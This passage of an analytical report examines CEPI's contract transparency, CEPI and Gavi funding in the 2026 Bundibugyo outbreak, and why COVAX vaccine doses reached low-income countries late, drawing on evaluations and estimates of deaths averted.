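Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, replied in February 2024 that the contracts contain confidential business information and that CEPI's partners do not allow it to publish them in full. He argued that guaranteeing confidentiality usually wins better terms from capable partners. CEPI's board and investors can see the full agreements on request, and a board committee reviews the access terms of any contract worth more than $20 million before CEPI signs it. CEPI had also published summaries of the access terms and the O'Neill review.

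Hatchett's argument is plausible for trade secrets such as manufacturing methods. It is less convincing for the number of doses a company must supply or the formula for their price, which outsiders need to know to judge whether CEPI has kept its promise. Internal review is no substitute for publication, and a grant the size of Moderna's would fall far below the $20 million threshold.

CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) adds that CEPI "cannot be responsible for the entire global health architecture". That is fair, since CEPI does not control government purchases or export bans. But it does control its contracts, so they are the natural place to hold it accountable.

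In response to the 2022 review, CEPI promised to put an access specialist on each project's monitoring committee and to make access an agenda item at every meeting. It said new contracts would normally include a commitment on price, such as a price cap or a formula based on production costs, with a right to audit those costs. It agreed to appoint an officer to check that partners publish their results, and it began an internal review of the two-step contracts it had used with Moderna and others.

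The chikungunya reviewers found that only one of the four agreements had set up a dedicated access group, although CEPI had signed some of the agreements before it made these promises. They recommended that CEPI keep a central record of its rights, including its licences and claims on stockpiles. CEPI would need such a record to act quickly in an outbreak.

### Joining push and pull funding in 2026

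The Center for Global Development's reviewers recommended that any successor to COVAX invest in research and manufacturing at the same time, and tie both to access commitments and advance purchases. They also suggested that CEPI consider taking on early purchasing.

CEPI and Gavi came closer to this model in the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, though they kept their separate roles. In June, CEPI provided the push funding for the vaccine from Oxford and the Serum Institute. In November, six days before the efficacy trial began, Gavi added the pull funding by committing to buy up to 1.5 million doses. The two steps came less than six months apart, compared with almost a year for Novavax. Serum now knows it will have a buyer if the vaccine works, which gives it a reason to prepare for large-scale production before the results arrive.

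The conditions on Gavi's purchase protect it from paying for a vaccine that does not work. But a promise to buy a successful vaccine does not by itself cover the cost of doses made early for one that fails. Unless CEPI or another push funder bears that risk, the manufacturer may wait for the results before making doses.

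## Why COVAX doses reached low-income countries late

COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little under one billion, most of them late in the year. Low-income countries had few other suppliers, so the delay hurt them most. Rich countries had ordered much of the early supply before COVAX could, and in April 2021 India stopped exports from COVAX's largest supplier. By the time doses became plentiful, many countries lacked the money, staff and freezers to use them quickly, and fewer people wanted them.

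Much of the evidence comes from two evaluations. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) covers March 2020 to December 2021 and draws on documents, interviews and six country case studies. The consultancy Itad produced it for Gavi's board, in association with the research organisation 3ie. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) covers purchasing in 2022 and 2023 and delivery within countries from 2020 to 2023. It draws on more than 60 interviews, a survey of 133 people in 62 countries and six further case studies. The evaluators had good access to COVAX's staff and records, but the agencies under review commissioned both studies. Itad also worked on the second study, with Cooper as deputy leader, so it is not a fully independent check on the first.

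### How a dose was meant to travel

Donors paid for doses for the 92 countries in the Advance Market Commitment (AMC), while richer participants paid for their own. Once Gavi had ordered a vaccine and WHO had listed it, a joint team from the two organisations divided the available doses among countries. UNICEF, or its counterpart in the Americas, then arranged shipment, and national health services stored the vaccine and gave the injections.

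Under WHO's allocation rule, every country would receive enough vaccine for 20% of its population before any country received more. WHO expected this to protect health workers, older people and others at high risk in most countries. The doses would come in rounds, in proportion to population. A country of 10 million people, for example, would need 4 million doses of a two-dose vaccine to reach 20%. If each round covered 3% of its population, it would receive 600,000 doses at a time and need almost seven rounds.

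COVAX aimed to give countries three months' notice of each delivery. Supply was so unpredictable that staff often had to divide small batches at short notice, and they ran each allocation round in 2021 differently.

Until September 2021 the rule also did not account for vaccines that countries had obtained elsewhere. COVAX allocated the United Kingdom 270,000 doses for April to June 2021, although 60% of people there had received a first dose by June. Gavi had legal obligations to the countries that paid, and data on other supplies were poor, but national vaccination rates were public. Cooper and colleagues conclude that COVAX missed an important chance to protect high-risk people in poorer countries while demand was strongest. A different rule would have sent scarce doses to the places that needed them most, though it would not have increased the supply.

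### What arrived, and when

The two billion doses consisted of 950 million for the AMC countries, up to 950 million for the countries that paid their own way and up to 100 million for refugees and others whom no government programme would reach. By the end of 2021 COVAX had delivered 957 million doses, of which 833 million went to AMC countries, or 88% of the AMC target. Gavi's *A preliminary assessment of COVAX's impact in lower-income countries* (2023) dates the 950 millionth AMC dose to mid-January 2022. Some accounts therefore call the AMC target missed and others call it met, depending on whether they count doses delivered after the deadline. The total of 957 million for all countries adds to the confusion because it is close to the AMC target of 950 million.

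The AMC target of 950 million doses was also lower than the 20% rule suggests. The 92 countries have about 3.9 billion people, so two doses for a fifth of them would be more than 1.5 billion. The target roughly fits the rule only without India, which had separate allocation terms.

COVAX began quickly by historical standards. India received doses in January 2021 and Ghana on 24 February, less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating. Poorer countries have typically waited years for new vaccines. Deliveries then stayed small and irregular until mid-2021, rose slowly in the third quarter and jumped in the fourth. By the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries, 89% of them to AMC countries. It supplied 74% of the doses low-income countries received.

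By the end of 2021, 9% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose. The worldwide figure on 8 December was 55.9%, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). Two years later, low-income countries had reached 36%. Worldwide, 66% of people had completed a full course by May 2023, so at least that share had received a first dose. RTI International dates the first vaccination in a low-income country to February 2022, which cannot be right if 9% of people there had received a dose by the end of 2021.

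By then, COVAX had delivered enough vaccine to give 22% of people in low-income countries a first dose, more than twice the share who had received one. Part of this gap arose because many doses arrived in a rush at the end of the year, and countries had not had time to use them. The rest was probably due to problems after the vaccine arrived.

### Late money and earlier orders

Gavi began raising money for the AMC in mid-2020. By December donors had pledged $2.4 billion but paid only $400 million, because many needed parliamentary or other approval first. Gavi's rules required it to have the money before placing binding orders, and its audit and finance committee would not at first let it use core funds while it waited for donors to pay. Gavi instead signed non-binding agreements with some companies. At the end of 2020 COVAX had only two binding purchase agreements, for 200 million doses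 from the Serum Institute of India and 170 million from AstraZeneca.

Rich countries had secured doses much faster than COVAX. By August 2020 the United States had agreements with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if the vaccines succeeded. The United Kingdom ordered more than five doses per person. CEPI's development budget was too small to secure a comparable early share for COVAX.

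COVAX insiders disagree about how much the lack of cash mattered. Some told Cooper and colleagues that it held back purchases, while several senior people said that it never delayed a finished deal. COVAX's first agreement with Pfizer, in January 2021, covered only 40 million doses, and it did not sign with Moderna or Johnson & Johnson until May, months after substantial funds had arrived. Cash was therefore probably not the main obstacle in those negotiations. More cash might still have helped in mid-2020, before the largest orders had filled the queue for doses, although the evaluators doubt that COVAX could ever have outbid rich countries.

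COVAX's low prices may also have delayed its doses. It paid up to an estimated $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. The lower price let donors' money buy more doses but gave companies a reason to supply other customers first. Many of the evaluators' interviewees believed that companies had done so. No manufacturer has admitted it, and companies do not publish the order in which they fill their contracts. Most of COVAX's agreements contained no enforceable delivery dates, so it could do little when doses came late.

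### India's export halt

COVAX relied most on the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In 2020 Gavi, with financing from the Gates Foundation, paid the company $300 million in advance. This was half the price of 200 million doses at $3 each, and the company was to use it to build extra manufacturing capacity for poorer countries. COVAX expected the Serum Institute to supply 64% of its doses for the first five months of 2021.

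India then suffered a severe second wave of COVID-19, and in April 2021 its government halted vaccine exports. COVAX's AMC countries received little from the company until late in the year. Some people had warned of an export ban, and UNICEF had earlier had similar trouble buying protective equipment from India. Cooper and colleagues still consider relying on the company reasonable, since COVAX had no other obvious supplier of such quantities in early 2021. COVAX's difficulty replacing those doses after the ban supports their view. It signed with six more companies between May and July, but some of their vaccines still lacked WHO's listing and others came slowly or in small amounts.

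The export halt reduced COVAX's supply, but the doses that stayed in India went to people in a lower-middle-income country with one of the world's worst outbreaks. Gavi estimates that India's vaccination campaign averted 3.6 million deaths in 2021, and more than 80% of the injections used the Serum Institute's AstraZeneca vaccine. Much of the harm from the halt fell on African countries with no other large supplier.

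### Donated doses and liability

COVAX's designers deliberately left donations out of their plans. In the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, poorer countries had depended on whatever vaccines rich countries did not need, and COVAX was meant to prevent a repeat. After India halted vaccine exports, COVAX had to turn to donations, which made up about half of its deliveries in 2021.

Gavi had few procedures ready for donated doses. A donation required an agreement between Gavi, the donor government and the manufacturer, and some donors specified which countries could have the doses. Some batches arrived close to their expiry date. Countries refused some of these, and others expired before use.

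The largest arrangement made supply far more predictable. In June 2021 the United States agreed to provide 500 million Pfizer doses made specifically for COVAX, and in September it doubled the number. The US government donated some of the doses, and COVAX paid for the rest. However, many countries did not have the ultra-cold freezers and special syringes that the vaccine needed.

Governments also had to accept indemnity agreements before doses could ship, because manufacturers wanted protection against legal claims over side effects from their new vaccines. COVAX created a no-fault compensation scheme, which paid people for serious side effects without a court case. All this was new to Gavi and took time, but the resulting delay is hard to separate from those caused by slow production and countries' own preparations in the same months. Cooper and colleagues recommend that international agencies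 settle liability terms before the next pandemic without moving the risk onto poorer countries or humanitarian organisations.

### Delivery funding and falling demand

Gavi at first expected others, mainly the World Bank, to pay for getting vaccines from the airport to the patient. In September 2020 it provided $150 million for refrigeration and technical help. But more of the World Bank's money went to buying vaccines than Gavi had expected, and the bank's loans and grants needed government approval. Gavi approved another $775 million in June 2021, four months after the first shipments to Africa. By the end of the year countries had asked for $400 million, of which Gavi had approved about $243 million.

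Several people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the evaluators that late funding had delayed vaccination campaigns there. The effect was probably smaller elsewhere in 2021, because countries had few doses to deliver for most of the year, but it grew as supply increased. Gavi eventually raised about $1.6 billion for delivery. Many of the people RTI International interviewed considered this enough, but countries often could not tell how much they would get or when. In Côte d'Ivoire, every partner had to sign before the coordinating unit could release money. Indonesia stopped applying after the first funding round, partly because the applications took so much work.

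Demand had meanwhile weakened. In Senegal, COVAX doses arrived after those from other suppliers, when interest had fallen. Rumours that the vaccines were inferior or part of a plan to limit African births discouraged people further. A researcher in Kenya pointed out that most people had already caught the virus by the time vaccines arrived in African countries. Late supply therefore partly caused the low demand that later left doses unused. At the start of 2022, COVAX had far more vaccine on order than countries wanted, and the excess could have cost it several billion dollars.

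Reluctance was only part of the problem. In January 2022 COVAX's partners began intensive work with 34 countries in which fewer than 10% of people had been vaccinated. The share of people fully vaccinated in these countries rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023. Other changes contributed, but the rise suggests that many people would accept a vaccine once a campaign reached them.

### Who had a say

For *'I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised'* (2025), Nunes, Mckee and colleagues reviewed 109 documents from COVAX's partner organisations and interviewed 23 people, including the researcher in Kenya, in early 2022. They found that Gavi consulted donors, UN agencies and the consulting firm McKinsey when it designed the AMC, but not the countries that would receive the vaccines. Those countries and civil society groups gained a place in COVAX's governance only in October 2020, after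 the main decisions had been made. Nunes and colleagues also argue that COVAX left existing patent rules and rich countries' power unchallenged, so it shared vaccines but not control over making them.

None of the 23 interviewees represented a recipient government. Ten were academics, three of them based in Kenya, and the others came from civil society, health partnerships and private companies, so the study is better evidence of how critics and insiders saw COVAX than of what governments would have done differently. Cooper and colleagues, who had much wider access, reached a similar conclusion about COVAX's early design. They found that donors and industry from the global North had shaped it, and that Gavi's staff had knowingly limited consultation to save time.

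COVAX staff replied that an emergency required quick decisions from the top. Some partnership and industry representatives in the Nunes study added that rich countries would not have joined on stricter terms. Gavi attributes the delays mainly to vaccine hoarding, export bans and late outside funding, and says that COVAX had to build its system while running it. Nunes and colleagues report that CEPI's own Equitable Access Committee called for broader engagement, particularly with African and Asian scientists, and that CEPI's mid-term review recommended bringing in more expertise from countries at risk.

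The need for speed is a fair defence of the first few weeks but a weaker one of the months that followed. Giving poorer countries more influence would probably not have freed many doses in early 2021, because others had already bought them. But it might have brought forward the change in the allocation rule and the money for delivery, and improved communication. Vietnam's health ministry had trouble planning between March and August 2021 because it did not know how many doses would come, when, or of which vaccine. Such frustrations led many countries to look for other sources, which further weakened COVAX's bargaining power.

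### Deaths averted and deaths avoidable

The best-known estimate of COVAX's benefit is that its vaccines averted 2.7 million deaths in the AMC countries by the end of 2022. Gavi commissioned the estimate from Imperial College London. *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths* (Cullinan, 2023) reports that it extends the model Watson and colleagues had used for the first year of vaccination.

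That model divides each country's population by age and follows people through infection, recovery and the loss of immunity. The researchers fitted it to the deaths in each country to estimate how readily the virus was spreading at each point. They then reran the model without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. They estimated that in the first year vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths worldwide, excluding China, and 7.4 million in the AMC countries.

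In the second run, the virus spreads as readily as it did in reality, apart from the effect of vaccines. Governments would probably have tightened restrictions and people would have taken more care as deaths rose, so the estimates are likely to be too high. They also depend heavily on which death figures are used. Many poor countries record only a small share of deaths, so the researchers preferred excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level, and used modelled figures where no count existed. This gave an estimate of about 180,000 deaths averted in low-income countries in the first year, compared with about 20,000 when they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths.

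COVAX supplied 30% of the doses in AMC countries by the end of 2022 but accounted for 21% of the deaths averted there. Excluding India, the figures are 44% and 34%. Late arrival is a likely reason for the gap, because a dose prevents fewer deaths if it arrives after a major wave. Gavi credits COVAX with 75% of the deaths that vaccines averted in low-income countries, or about 360,000. Most of the 2.7 million deaths that COVAX is credited with averting were therefore in lower-middle-income countries. RTI International places the majority in Africa, but Gavi's figures imply that only about a quarter were there. The total would be lower if some countries could have obtained the doses elsewhere.

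Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had fully vaccinated 20% of its people by the end of 2021, and 111% more if each had reached WHO's later target of 40%. They scaled up each country's actual roll-out proportionally but kept its start date, so their estimates miss much of the benefit of earlier doses.

*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models the effect of timing separately for 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries. If these countries had vaccinated people at the same daily rate as selected rich countries, they could have avoided 54% to 94% of their COVID-19 deaths. Starting earlier, with no additional doses, could have prevented 6% to 50%. The first scenario assumes that health services could have vaccinated people that quickly, which is doubtful for many of these countries given the delivery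 problems of 2021 and 2022.

The largest estimate appears in Madani (2026), *Best Practices in Global Vaccination Roll-Out to Reduce Health Inequity*, a United Nations University brief that Watson co-wrote. It reports that a global roll-out starting 100 days after scientists sequenced the virus could have saved more than 8 million lives by the end of 2021. Vaccination would have begun around 20 April 2020, nearly eight months earlier than it did. The 100-day goal is CEPI's own, and its *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024) estimates that 4.8 million of the lives saved would have been in lower-middle-income countries.

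This scenario assumes that developers could have had a safe and effective vaccine ready by then, although Moderna had given its first trial injection only five weeks earlier. According to *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines*, it also assumes that countries would have kept up their other measures against the virus, though governments with a vaccine might have relaxed them sooner. Greater investment in manufacturing and health systems could have saved about 3 million more people. That estimate is more relevant to COVAX's problems because it depends on how many doses factories could make and how quickly countries could use them.
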